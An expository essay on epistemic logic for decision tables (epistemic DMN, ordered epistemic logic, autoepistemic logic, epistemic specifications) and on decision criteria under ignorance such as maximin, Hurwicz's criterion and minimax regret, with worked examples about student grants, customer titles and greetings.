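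If the college knows too little about a student to make one of these decisions, it interviews the student.

This can be written in two layers. The lower theory T contains the student's record and the six outcomes above, as rules with objective conditions. The upper theory approves the grant if K[T][outcome = approve], rejects it if K[T][outcome = reject], and otherwise calls for an interview. The six worlds give 63 knowledge states. Three worlds lead to approval, so seven states guarantee it. Two worlds lead to rejection, so three states guarantee that. The other 53 states lead to an interview.

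These rules amount to the agreement check from the previous section with "interview" as the default. This is enough for the grants, because the college responds to every kind of doubt with an interview. Titles need a more detailed upper layer, in which the company uses "Lady" if it knows that the title is "Ms" or "Mrs" but not which, and "Customer" if it knows less than that.

A middle layer can hold assumptions about the records. Suppose the college's database lists every student with high marks but does not state that the other students lack them. Vlaeminck and colleagues add a theory above the database with the rule that a student lacks high marks unless the database establishes that they have them. The college can apply this rule to marks, for which its records are complete, without applying it to minority status, for which they are incomplete. A default in a decision table does not allow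 this distinction.

### The published grant table

Marković and colleagues' own table has only one layer, and it tests each input separately.

| A | Marks | Minority | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | – | Approve |
| 2 | Fair | No | Interview |
| 3 | Fair | Yes | Approve |
| 4 | Fair | ¬K | Interview |
| 5 | Low | – | Reject |
| 6 | ¬K | – | Interview |

They write that this table models their description correctly, but it differs from the layered rules in three of the 63 knowledge states. Suppose the college learns that Mike belongs to a minority. His marks are still either fair or high, and he qualifies either way. Row 6 nevertheless calls for an interview, because the college does not know his exact marks. The layered rules approve the grant, and so would Gelfond's rule with K, since Mike is eligible in both sets of beliefs.

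| What the college knows | Layered rules | Published table |
|---|---|---|
| High marks, minority status unknown | Approve | Approve |
| Fair marks, minority status unknown | Interview | Interview |
| High or fair marks, belongs to a minority | Approve | Interview |
| High marks and no minority, or fair marks and a minority | Approve | Interview |
| High marks, or fair marks and a minority | Approve | Interview |

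The fourth line could arise if two applicants share a name, like the father and son in the registrar's files. Both should get the grant, so the college does not need to find out which applicant is which.

A new row for "high or fair" marks and known minority status would give Mike the grant, but row 6 would still match and call for an interview, so the table would also need an order of priority. The last two lines of the comparison are harder to fix because they depend on a link between marks and minority status, and each cell tests only one of the two. The description calls for an interview when the information is insufficient, and in these three cases it is sufficient. A college might still prefer the published table if it never awards money without exact marks on file.

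Chaining two decision tables would not reproduce the layered rules. DMN lets one table use the result of another, and Marković and colleagues translate this link into a K that refers to the lower table. But they also put K around the lower table's own cells. Neither "high" nor "fair" is known for Mike, so a lower table with only the complete cases has no matching row and gives an error. The lower layer must work out the outcome separately in each world, which requires objective conditions.

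### One decision or an error

Rules like these can be read in several ways. Suppose a company still uses the original three-row title table, with K around each cell, and its possible titles are Mr, Ms, Mrs and Lady. The gender field is blank, so no row applies.

If the rows are read as plain if-then statements, all four titles are compatible with them, because a statement whose condition is false restricts nothing. If the rows are instead read as equivalences, such as "the title is Mr if and only if K[male]", they rule out Mr, Ms and Mrs, because the conditions for those titles are false. The title must have some value, so it is Lady, and the company addresses letters to men as "Lady" though no rule recommends it. Marković and colleagues warn that equivalences can produce a single wrong answer like this when a table is incomplete.

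They read the rows as a *definition* instead, so a title is correct only if some row provides it. When no row applies, no title satisfies the definition, and the result is an error. The same happens if two matching rows give different titles, because a customer cannot have both. Equivalences would also work if the rule-writer added one for each title that has no row, such as "the title is Lady if and only if false", but it is easy to forget one.

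Definitions also ensure that there is never more than one decision. Each condition concerns what T establishes, so once T is fixed, each condition is true or false regardless of which world is actual. The same rows therefore apply in every world, and they give one decision, conflicting decisions or none.

An error is better than a wrong title, but the rule-writer still has to find the gap. An example table by Marković and Denecker has such a gap. It gives a bonus to people whose first contract dates from 1980 or earlier, and no bonus if the contract is later, if they never had one, or if the company does not know whether they had one. Suppose the company knows that someone's first contract dates from either 1979 or 1981. It does not know that the year was 1980 or earlier, nor that it was later, so the first two rows do not apply. It knows there was a contract, so the last two rows do not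 apply either, and the table gives no decision.

The additional row must apply only when the company does not know on which side of the limit the contract year falls. If it applied whenever the exact year was unknown, it could overlap with the row for early contracts. For example, if the company knows only that the year was 1978 or 1979, the person is certainly entitled to the bonus, but both rows would match.

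Yes-or-no properties need extra care, because a definition makes such a property false when no rule makes it true. If "interview" is a property of students, the college does not interview a student whom the rules miss, and no error appears. A rule-writer who wants a warning about such gaps can instead define a variable with the values "yes" and "no".

### Epistemic DMN in software

Marković and colleagues call their notation epistemic DMN and translate its tables into ordered epistemic logic. Their 2023 paper gives the translation only for the hit policy "any", which corresponds directly to a definition. The other policies need further axioms.

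The software builds on cDMN, an extension of DMN from the same university. According to KU Leuven's *Welcome to the cDMN documentation!*, users write their tables in a spreadsheet, and a converter passes them to a reasoning engine called IDP-Z3. The engine works with first-order logic extended with features such as arithmetic and definitions. According to KU Leuven's *idp engine* page, it relies on Z3, a general-purpose program that checks whether a set of formulas can be true together.

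IDP-Z3 has no K operator, but Vlaeminck and colleagues describe how to evaluate K with such an engine. For each statement K[T][p], the program uses the engine to check whether T has a model in which p is false. It replaces K[T][p] with "false" if there is such a model and with "true" if there is none. It starts with the K statements that refer to the lowest theories and works upwards until no K remains. The five-row title table contains only four different K statements, for male, female, single and married, so four queries determine which rows apply.

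Marković and colleagues report that their system can also use the same tables in reverse, to find the minimal requirements on the inputs for a given decision, such as what the college must know before it can award a grant.

Marković and Denecker's 2024 version adds *Known tables*, in which the user enters what is known about the inputs. A row can list several values, such as "1959, 1961" for a year of birth, or give a range, such as 8 to 10 for the time. An input that may not exist, such as a graphics card, has a second input that records whether it does. A row must check that there is a card before it tests the card's type, although the software does not yet enforce this.

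### Checking the greeting results

Marković and Denecker use this version to solve the 2016 greeting challenge, and argue that their solution is correct and complete. They match each row of their tables with a rule in the specification and list the decisions for five knowledge states. They do not test every state, since by their count there are 768 worlds and about 1.6 × 10²³¹ states. Their count leaves out customers without a graphics card, who would bring the number of worlds to 960.

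Each of the five cases has a greeting, a title and a message, and 14 of these 15 decisions agree with the specification. The exception is the greeting for a customer whose local time is 11 o'clock in summer. The results give "Good Morning", but summer afternoons start at 11 in the specification, and the second row of the published greeting table also gives "Good Afternoon".

The message table also conflicts with the specification. If the company does not know whether a customer has a graphics card, the specification calls for a poll, but the last row of the published table gives the discount offer, which is meant for people without a card. The results include such a customer and correctly give the poll. Software that used the table's last row would send the wrong message in 15 of the 31 knowledge states about the card.

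In both cases, the published tables cannot have produced the published results. Both mistakes look like slips in writing up the paper, and neither affects the meaning of K, but they weaken the argument for correctness, which depends on an exact match between rows and rules. A fuller check was possible because the three decisions depend on separate inputs. Titles have 15 knowledge states and messages have 31, few enough to check individually. Only the greeting, with 48 worlds and about 280 trillion knowledge states, has too many.

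The greeting table has the same weakness as the grant table. It has four rows for summer, four for winter, four for when the season is unknown, and a last row that gives "Hello" if no earlier row applies. Evening starts at 17:00 in summer and 16:00 in winter. If the season is unknown, the evening greeting requires the company to know that the time is between 17:00 and 21:00, which is evening in both seasons.

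Now suppose that clocks in the customer's region are one hour ahead in summer, and that the company knows the standard time there but not whether summer time applies. It is either 16 o'clock in winter or 17 o'clock in summer. Both are evening, but the company does not know that the time is 17 or later, so the table gives "Hello". The specification requires "Good Evening" if the company knows that one of several combinations of season and time holds. This could mean that the company must know which combination holds, or only that it must know that one of them does, as it does here.

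Two layers would solve this with fewer rows. The lower theory would contain the eight rows for summer and winter, with objective conditions. The upper theory would use K to test whether a greeting is correct in every remaining world, and fall back on "Hello" if none is. The customer would get "Good Evening" without the four rows for an unknown season. If the company later changed when the summer evening starts, it would only have to change the two summer rows on either side of that boundary.

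## What such rules can and cannot express

Marković and colleagues claim that ordered epistemic logic can express every epistemic decision function when there are finitely many input variables, such as gender and marital status, each with finitely many values. They say that for any assignment of decisions to knowledge states, some theory gives exactly those decisions and has no model for the knowledge states that are assigned no decision. The claim is true, but their proof fails. The same mistake makes their matching claim about epistemic DMN false.

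### The proof and a repair

The proof writes one rule for each knowledge state that has a decision, so the condition of each rule has to describe one knowledge state. Marković and colleagues build the condition by going through the variables one at a time and listing the values that remain possible. Suppose the company knows that a customer is either a single man or a married woman. Gender can be male or female, and marital status can be single or married, so the condition is

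K[male or female] and K[single or married].

A company that knows nothing about the customer gets the same condition, because the same values are possible. Companies in five other knowledge states also get it. The 15 knowledge states in the title problem have only nine different conditions.

The condition above is also true in every knowledge state, since every customer in the example is male or female and single or married. A rule for ignorance therefore still applies when the company knows more. This means more than one rule can apply in the same state, although Marković and colleagues argue that exactly one does. If we build the rules for the five-row title table in this way, the rule for total ignorance gives everyone the title "Customer". In the six states where the company knows the customer's gender, another rule gives "Mr", "Ms", "Mrs" or "Lady", and the theory has no model because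 the titles conflict. The rules work only in the nine states where "Customer" is correct.

The proof can be repaired by listing whole worlds instead of the values of each variable. For a knowledge state E, the condition becomes

K[one of the worlds in E is actual] and, for each world w in E, not-K[not w].

The first part excludes every world outside E, and the second requires every world in E to remain possible. Together they are true in knowledge state E and no other. For the customer above, the condition is K[single man or married woman], not-K[not a single man], and not-K[not a married woman]. For total ignorance, the first part is trivially true, so the other four parts determine the state. With these conditions, only one rule applies in each state, so the theorem holds.

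The theorem does not guarantee short rules. The repaired proof needs up to 15 rules for titles and about 280 trillion for greetings. A rule-writer can often combine these into fewer rules, as the title table does with five rows, but not always. With two options and n worlds, there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) ways to assign an option to every knowledge state, so most of these assignments take about 2ⁿ binary digits to write down in any notation. A plain list of knowledge states and decisions can also express every function, so the case for K depends on whether the functions that people want have short rules.

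### Knowledge that spans two columns

Marković and colleagues state the same theorem for epistemic DMN and describe its proof as analogous. The repair does not work there, because each cell of a decision table constrains only one variable. A cell can contain "single or married" but not "single man or married woman".

A table can distinguish "male", "female" and "unknown" for gender, and three similar cases for marital status, so it can sort the 15 knowledge states into only nine groups. Seven states fall into the same group because they all leave both gender and marital status open. They are total ignorance, "single man or married woman", "married man or single woman", and the four states in which the company has ruled out just one of the four combinations of gender and marital status. With five titles, a table can express 6⁹ functions, or about 10 million, which is about one in 47,000 of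 all the functions. The theorem is therefore false as stated.

The difference can matter when the company wants to ask customers only for the missing details it needs to choose their title. If it knows only that a customer is either a single man or a married woman, one question is enough, because the answer about gender also reveals the marital status. If it knows nothing about a customer, it may need to ask two. No table of this kind can select the right form for both customers.

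The same difficulty affects Marković and Denecker's greeting table, which fails for afternoons as it did for evenings. If the company knows that the customer's local time is either 11 o'clock in summer or 12 o'clock in winter, "Good Afternoon" is right in both worlds, but no afternoon row applies, so the table gives "Hello".

Adding more rows to the table would not help. Suppose instead that the company knows that the time is 11 or 12, and nothing about the season. It could be 11 o'clock in winter, which is still morning, so "Hello" is correct. Both cases have the same possible times and the same possible seasons, so any table that tests time and season separately must give the same greeting in both. Such a table can distinguish at most about 50 million of the roughly 280 trillion knowledge states about the time and season.

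Marković and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that epistemic DMN can reproduce any method that scores options and picks the best. The college's grants are a counterexample. Suppose a correct approval or rejection scores 2, a wrong one scores 0, and an interview always scores 1. Suppose also that the college knows a student either has high marks and no minority status, or has fair marks and minority status. Approval is then sure to score 2, so maximin approves the grant. If the college knows only that the marks are high or fair, approval could score 0, so maximin calls for an interview. A table that tests marks and minority status separately cannot distinguish these cases.

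If a company stores its data field by field, as most arguably do, a table can separate all the knowledge states that arise for titles. In Marković and Denecker's software, for example, users enter what they know about each variable separately, which allows exactly nine states. But other states arise as soon as the company adds a fact that links two fields, such as that all its female customers are married. Using such facts is one of the main reasons for translating tables into logic.

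A rule-writer could also merge the two columns into one, with values such as "single man" and "married woman". If the rows list smaller sets of values before larger ones and the first matching row applies, the table can separate all 15 states. But for the greeting, the merged column would have 48 values, and the table would lose much of the readability that makes decision tables popular. The two-layer rules for grants and greetings avoid this because they apply K to the outcome and leave the combinations of facts to the lower layer.

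### When a theory refers to its own knowledge

In the layered logic, K always refers to a lower theory, such as the registrar's file. Other logics let a theory refer to its own knowledge. The most influential is *autoepistemic logic*, which Robert Moore developed in the 1980s to model an ideally rational agent reflecting on its own beliefs.

Self-reference makes it harder to determine what a theory establishes, because this depends on which K statements are true, and that in turn depends on what the theory establishes. Moore's solution is to guess a set of worlds, use it to evaluate every K, and then collect the worlds in which the theory is true. If they form the same set, that set is *stable* and counts as a possible state of belief.

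A theory can have no stable sets, one, or several. The three theories below concern a person whose file is empty.

| Theory | If we guess that the registrar knows the person is married | If we guess that the registrar does not know this | Stable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| If not-K[married], then married | Either status is possible | Married | None |
| If not-K[married], then not married | Either status is possible | Not married | One: not married |
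| If K[married], then married | Married | Either status is possible | Two: married; either status |

The first theory has the form of Gelfond's rule "p, if p is not known", and every guess fails under it. The second is a sensible default that treats people as unmarried unless there is evidence otherwise. The third has a stable set in which the registrar is certain that the person is married, with only that belief to support it, even though the theory looks trivial because whatever is known is true. Vlaeminck and colleagues report several attempts to exclude such self-supporting sets. Konolige's has the drawback that equivalent theories can give different results.

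If we replace K with K[file], each theory has exactly one result. The file is empty, so K[file][married] is false. The first theory implies that the person is married, which is no longer paradoxical because this conclusion does not change the file. The second implies that the person is not married, and the third implies neither.

The label on K can also change what a rule requires. Suppose the office must request a certificate if the person's divorce is not known, and the registrar learns of the divorce by telephone. The registrar must request the certificate if K refers to the file, but the rule does not apply if K refers to everything the registrar has been told. Vlaeminck and colleagues give an abstract example of this kind. They also prove that the two logics agree if each fact belongs to a single layer and the theory stays consistent whichever K statements are true.

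### Only knowing

The repaired proof needs long conditions because K[p] does not exclude further knowledge. K[female] is true if the company knows that the customer is a woman, whether or not it also knows that she is married. Hector Levesque's 1990 paper *All I Know* introduced an operator for "all I know is that p", usually written O[p]. O[p] is true when the knowledge state contains every world in which p is true and no others. O[female] is therefore true only if the company knows that the customer is a woman and knows nothing about her marital status.

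With this operator, the rule for the customer above needs only the condition O[single man or married woman], which expresses the same thing as the repaired condition written with K. Marković and colleagues mention that decision models often need "only knowing". The layered logic partly provides it, because whatever a theory T leaves open counts as unknown without anyone having to state it.

Levesque's operator O does not remove the problems of self-reference. Two knowledge states satisfy O[if K[married], then married], and they are the two stable sets in the last row of the table. If the statement inside O contains no K, exactly one knowledge state satisfies the whole formula.

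### Thirty years of epistemic specifications

Gelfond's *epistemic specifications*, a language for logic programs with K, also allows self-reference. In this language, K p is true when p belongs to all of a program's *answer sets*, the sets of beliefs that the rules allow. A *world view* is a collection of answer sets that agrees with the K statements used to derive it.

Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021), in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*, recount how Teodor Przymusinski noticed that the rule "p, if K[p]" has two world views under Gelfond's original definition, one without p and one with it. The world view with p violates the principle that rational reasoners believe only what they are forced to believe.

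Nobody is likely to write this rule on purpose, but more reasonable rules can have the same effect. Fandinno and colleagues give the example of a property that spreads along the links of a graph. For instance, a rule could place a company under sanctions if its owner is known to be under sanctions. Suppose company A is under sanctions and owns B, while C and D own each other. In one world view, only A and B are under sanctions. In the other, C and D are too, each because the other is.

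In 2011 Gelfond changed the definition of K so that a true K[p] is replaced with p instead of "true". The rule then becomes "p, if p", which supports nothing, so the second world view disappears. But the change fails for a program with the rules "p or q", "p, if K[q]" and "q, if K[p]". This program still has a world view in which the reasoner believes both p and q, although the first rule supports only one of them at a time.

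Many other definitions followed. Fandinno and colleagues compare six of them on five properties. Only one, from 2019, has all five, and even that one allows some beliefs that appear to have no support.

One of these properties, *splitting*, is especially relevant to decisions. It lets one solve a program layer by layer from the bottom up. Without it, a requirement about the decision can change what the agent knows. Suppose the file shows that a person is divorced or widowed. The registrar may use a short form if K[widowed], and an office instruction requires the short form. This example has the same structure as a program that Fandinno and colleagues discuss. Under four of the six definitions, the program entails that the person is widowed, because that is the only way to satisfy the instruction. Under the other two, it has no world view, which correctly shows that the registrar cannot follow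 the instruction. The layered logic also yields a contradiction.

Fandinno and colleagues list 14 programs for computing world views, of which nine use definitions that would make the person widowed and five use the original definition, which would not. They also judge that the available programs need substantial work before industry can use them.

Researchers still disagree about some rules that use M, the other operator in Gelfond's language besides K. M[p] means that p is in at least one answer set. A rule might put people on a watch list if, for all anyone knows, they may already be on it, which has the form "p, if M[p]". This rule has two candidate world views, one with the person on the list and one without. Shen and Eiter (2025), in *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle*, accept only the first, because they want a reasoner to assume that there is no evidence for a statement unless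 this leads to a contradiction. Since M[p] means that there is no evidence against p, the reasoner assumes M[p], and p follows. Su (2025), in *Pearce's Characterisation in an Epistemic Domain*, reports that some researchers accept both world views, while others accept only one but disagree about which. Su does not take sides, since different answers may suit different problems, but proposes a separate operator for "possible" under which the rule would put nobody on the list.

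Decision rules like those for titles and grants avoid these disputes because they test only what is known about the inputs, not what is known about the decision itself. The disputes concern programs with circular references or with requirements like the one about the short form.

### What layering makes easier

Some rules look circular only because they use one word for two stages of a process. Marković and colleagues describe a college that first selects students for interview as before and, if there are too few, fills the remaining places with students who have low marks. In a single program, whether to interview a student then depends on how many students the college interviews. With two layers, the upper rules can count the students that the lower rules selected.

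Layering also reduces computation. Checking whether a lower theory has a model in which the statement inside K is false is an *NP* problem, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check but may take a long time to find. Vlaeminck and colleagues show that, over a finite domain and with fixed rules, a program can evaluate a layered theory using a number of such checks that is at most polynomial in the size of the database. The class of problems solvable in this way is called Δ₂ᵖ.

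Even a single K can be hard to evaluate. Vlaeminck and colleagues use a database that lists all the links in a network. The K statement in their rule is true if the database rules out every set of nodes in which no two are linked and every node outside the set is linked to one inside it. The database has no information about which nodes are chosen, so the statement is true only if no such set exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

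Self-reference adds a search for the right guess. Deciding whether an autoepistemic theory has a stable set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the class where a program may guess a solution and then check it with an NP solver. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than Δ₂ᵖ, but nobody has proved it. *Epistemic Logic Programs* (Eiter, Fichte and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding results for programs in Gelfond's style, using Shen and Eiter's 2016 definition of world views.

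| Language, without variables | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered epistemic logic | Does the theory have a model? | Within Δ₂ᵖ |
| Autoepistemic logic | Is there a stable set? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Epistemic logic programs without "or" in conclusions | Is there a world view? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Epistemic logic programs with "or" in conclusions | Is there a world view? | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

Σ₃ᵖ is the next class up, where a guess may be checked with a solver for Σ₂ᵖ problems. Without K, programs with "or" are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so K adds one level. Rules with variables, such as "interview any student X whose eligibility is unknown", are much harder if the rules are part of the input. The problem then takes exponential time even for a machine that can guess and has a Σ₂ᵖ solver. Programs with no negation and no "or" are much easier, and take polynomial time if they have no variables.

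These complexity results are for the worst case. The title table needs only four checks on a tiny theory, so its complexity class makes no practical difference. Complexity matters more for a problem like the hospital schedule, which has many rooms, patients and days.

### What layering makes harder

A layered theory has only one result, which is a drawback if several are acceptable. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and nobody is both a dove and a hawk. In the layered version, each default is checked only against the basic facts, which don't rule it out, so the theory reaches the contradiction that Nixon was both. Ray Reiter's *default logic* gives two results, one in which he is a dove and one in which he is a hawk.

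Vlaeminck and colleagues think the contradiction is often more useful, because it shows the writer that they need to specify which default takes priority. This argument works well for decision rules, since a registrar who receives two answers still has to choose one. They concede that the layered structure is unsuitable when the writer wants several results.

Layering also makes it harder to search among many combinations of actions. Fandinno and colleagues describe a computer that attackers could take over through either of two network services. The defenders do not know which conditions for an attack are met, but want to be certain that no attack can succeed. They can close either service, both or neither. An epistemic logic program can treat each closure as a choice and reject any combination that could let an attack succeed, which leaves only closing both services.

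A layered theory can solve this small problem by testing each of the four combinations with a condition such as K[if both services are closed, no attack succeeds]. With ten measures, it would need 1,024 conditions, whereas the self-referential program needs only a few rules per measure. A particular case may have a shorter layered version. But choosing settings that work in every possible world is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general, so if Σ₂ᵖ is harder than Δ₂ᵖ, no efficient method can translate every such problem into a layered theory.

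## How decision theory chooses under ignorance

Rules with K assign decisions directly to knowledge states. In decision theory, the agent first gives every option a utility in every world. A *criterion* then turns each option's utilities into a single value, and the agent takes the option with the best value. The same criterion applies in every knowledge state, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each one. But there are several criteria, and they often select different options.

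Suppose an agent has three options, cannot rule out any of three worlds, and has no probabilities for them.

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 |

An option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree that an agent should not choose a dominated option. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the hard part is choosing among options that nothing dominates. None of the three options in the table is dominated.

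### Five criteria

*Maximin* compares the options by their worst outcomes. These are 4 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so maximin picks A.

*Leximin* also compares the worst outcomes first, but it breaks ties by comparing the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. It picks A here too. The two criteria differ if we add an option that gives 4, 4 and 9, which dominates A. Maximin ranks the new option and A equally because the worst outcome of each is 4, but leximin ranks the new option higher.

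*Hurwicz's criterion*, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, takes a weighted average of the best and the worst outcome. If the weight on the best outcome is *a*, then A scores 4, B scores 8*a*, and C scores 7*a* + 2(1 − *a*), or 2 + 5*a*. The criterion chooses A if *a* is below 0.4, C if it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and B if it is above two thirds. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) puts the stated weight on the best outcome, while *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) puts it on the worst. A stated weight of 0.3 therefore leads to A in Maskin's version and to B in Denœux's.

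The *principle of insufficient reason* treats all the worlds as equally likely and compares the averages. B has the highest, at 5.33.

*Minimax regret* compares each outcome with the best one available to the agent in the same world. The best utilities in the three worlds are 4, 8 and 8, so the regrets are 0, 4 and 4 for A, 4, 0 and 0 for B, and 2, 3 and 1 for C. C has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the choice under minimax regret.

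| Option | Worst outcome | Hurwicz score | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 8*a* | 5.33 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 + 5*a* | 4.67 | 3 |

The rescuers of the trapped miners should leave both shafts open under maximin, minimax regret and equal probabilities. They should block a shaft only under Hurwicz's criterion with a weight above 0.9 on the best outcome.

The criteria do not generally agree. Denœux gives an example with five stocks and three economic scenarios. One stock is dominated. Each of the other four comes first under at least one criterion, if we include *maximax*, which compares only the best outcomes. Denœux finds this disturbing and concludes that we need general principles for choosing between criteria.

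### Milnor's comparison

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), an early study of such principles, the mathematician John Milnor listed conditions that a reasonable criterion might satisfy and checked four criteria against them. All four satisfy the basic conditions, for example that the labels of the worlds don't matter and that an option better than another in every world ranks higher. The criteria differ in which of four other conditions they satisfy.

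| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Equal probabilities | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an option does not change the order of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bonus for every option in one world does not change the order | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a world in two does not change the order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than either | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

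The worked table shows how minimax regret fails the condition about available options. When all three options are available, it picks C. If A becomes unavailable, the best utility in world 1 drops from 4 to 2. The largest regret is then 2 for B and 3 for C, so the agent switches from C to B, even though they would not have chosen A. Calculating regrets for two options at a time doesn't solve the problem, because B then beats C and C beats A, but A and B tie.

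Some economists don't consider this a serious flaw. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) cites Amartya Sen's argument that satisfying such a condition is not in itself a good reason to adopt a criterion, and adds that the choice with the smallest regret is never dominated if it is unique. That may satisfy an economist who evaluates a policy once, but the college would find it harder to explain to a student that their grant depended on an option nobody would have chosen.

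Maximin fails the condition about bonuses. Suppose every option gives 10 more in world 1. The agent gets this bonus whichever option they choose, so it seems irrelevant. But the worst outcomes are now 4 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, so maximin switches from A to B. Hurwicz's criterion now picks B for cautious agents and A for optimistic ones, reversing its earlier choices. A defender of maximin can reply that the bonus does matter, because the only reason to avoid B was that it could leave the agent with nothing in world 1, and now it can't.

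Equal probabilities depend on how we divide the worlds, as the marital statuses showed, so the choice can depend on the division too. If we split world 1 into two worlds with the same outcomes, all three options have an average of 4. If we split it into three, A has the highest average. In Denœux's example, an investor splits one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, which does not affect any stock. The split changes which stock has the highest average, and learning that there is no life on Mars changes it back.

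Hurwicz's criterion can violate the condition about coin tosses. Suppose one bet pays 1 if it rains and another pays 1 if it doesn't. With a weight of 0.75 on the best outcome, each bet scores 0.75. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected payment is 0.5 whatever the weather, so the coin toss scores 0.5. The criterion therefore ranks the toss below either bet, although the toss always leads to one of them.

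### Only the best and worst outcomes

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts that Hurwicz was less interested in the weighted average than in the whole family of criteria that use only the best and worst outcomes. He and Kenneth Arrow showed that a criterion must belong to this family if its ranking of the options does not depend on which others are available, on the labels of the worlds or on how we split those worlds, and if it never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it.

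The middle outcome of option C, which gives 2, 5 and 7, makes no difference to how good C is. To prove this, we can compare an option that gives 2, 2, 7 with one that gives 7, 7, 2. Each gives the same outcome in worlds 1 and 2, so we can merge these worlds and compare 2, 7 with 7, 2. These differ only in the labels of the worlds, so they are equally good. Relabelling the worlds also shows that 7, 7, 2 is as good as 2, 7, 7. Therefore 2, 2, 7 and 2, 7, 7 are equally good. C is at least as good as the first and at most as good as the second, so all three are equally good.

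This means that an option that gives 1 in ninety-nine of a hundred worlds and 0 in the last must count as just as good as one that gives 0 in the ninety-nine and 1 in the last. Most people would prefer the first, but this preference treats the ninety-nine worlds together as more likely than the remaining one. A completely ignorant agent has no basis for this, since someone else could have described the ninety-nine as a single world.

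Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, reach the same conclusion for agents who know even less. Their agents know the possible outcomes of each option, but have no list of worlds linking the outcomes of one option to those of another.

### A conflict between the conditions

Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions conflict with the principle that a dominated option is strictly worse than the option that dominates it. Gustafsson (2022) proves this in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. An option that gives 2, 1 is as good as one that gives 1, 2, because only the labels of the worlds differ. If we split the second world, the options become 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2, and they are still equally good. Swapping the first and last worlds turns 1, 2, 2 into 2, 2, 1, so these two are also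 equally good. So 2, 1, 1 is as good as 2, 2, 1, although 2, 2, 1 dominates it.

Every criterion must therefore lack some desirable property. Maximin and Hurwicz's criterion sometimes rank a dominated option as equal to the one that dominates it. Leximin avoids this, but it depends on how we split worlds. It ranks 2, 1 and 1, 2 equally, but if we split the second world in two, it prefers 1, 2, 2 to 2, 1, 1. Minimax regret depends on which options are available and can also rank a dominated option as equal to the one that dominates it. Discarding dominated options before applying maximin solves the dominance problem, but the resulting criterion also depends on which options are available. It ranks 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2 equally until 2, 2, 1 becomes available, which rules out 2, 1, 1 but not 1, 2, 2.

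Gustafsson concludes that every plausible criterion is sensitive to how we divide worlds, so this sensitivity is no special objection to equal probabilities. One could look for a correct division, for example by counting two worlds as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Gustafsson expects this to produce a huge number of worlds.

The conditions are not equally important for decision rules in an office. The worlds come from the fields on a form, which change over time. If the registrar's office adds a field for the date of a divorce, "divorced" splits into many worlds while "single" remains one. Assigning all worlds equal probability could then change decisions for which the date is irrelevant. Maximin would not be affected. Its weakness is that it can tie an option with one that dominates it, but this is much easier to notice and correct.

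### When only the order of outcomes counts

Averages, regrets and Hurwicz scores require utilities that measure how much better one outcome is than another. The usual way to obtain them is to ask people to choose between lotteries with known probabilities. Maskin thinks it "perhaps a bit odd" to rely on probabilistic axioms in a theory that rejects probabilities, and examines what happens if utilities only rank the outcomes.

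Any change of scale that preserves the order should then leave the choice the same. Replacing every utility in the worked table with its square root preserves the order of the outcomes, and maximin and leximin still pick A. But the averages become 2 for A, 1.89 for B and 2.10 for C, so the choice under equal probabilities changes from B to C.

Maskin starts from four conditions. The order of the options must not depend on which others are available or on the labels of the worlds, a dominated option must be strictly worse, and worlds where all the options have equally good outcomes must not matter. If only the order of the utilities is meaningful, the criterion must be leximin or its optimistic counterpart, which compares the best outcomes first. Only leximin remains if the agent does not always act as if the best will happen. This result assumes either that there are infinitely many ranks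 of outcomes or that a weak form of the splitting condition holds. If differences between utilities are also meaningful and small changes in utilities never cause jumps in the ranking, the same four conditions lead to giving all worlds equal probability.

Maximin follows from a slightly different list of conditions. The list keeps the requirement that only the order of outcomes counts, adds the full splitting condition and the ban on jumps, and requires only that an option lose to another that is better in every world. These results are a good argument for maximin or leximin if a rule-writer can rank the outcomes but cannot say how much better one is than another.

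### Expected utility and Savage's theorem

When the agent has probabilities, the standard criterion is *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average from the umbrella example. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave its best-known justification. They considered preferences among lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and set three conditions. The agent must rank all lotteries consistently. No lottery may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. And if the agent prefers one lottery to another, they must still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. An agent who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility for some utility function.

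Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives the agent's probabilities from preferences among options instead of assuming them. Suppose the registrar can choose between two bets with the same prize, one won if the person with the missing page is widowed and the other if they are divorced. A registrar who prefers the first bet treats "widowed" as more probable. The four marital statuses alone are not enough to turn such comparisons into numbers, so Savage requires that the agent can divide the worlds as finely as necessary, for example by the results of a long series of coin tosses.

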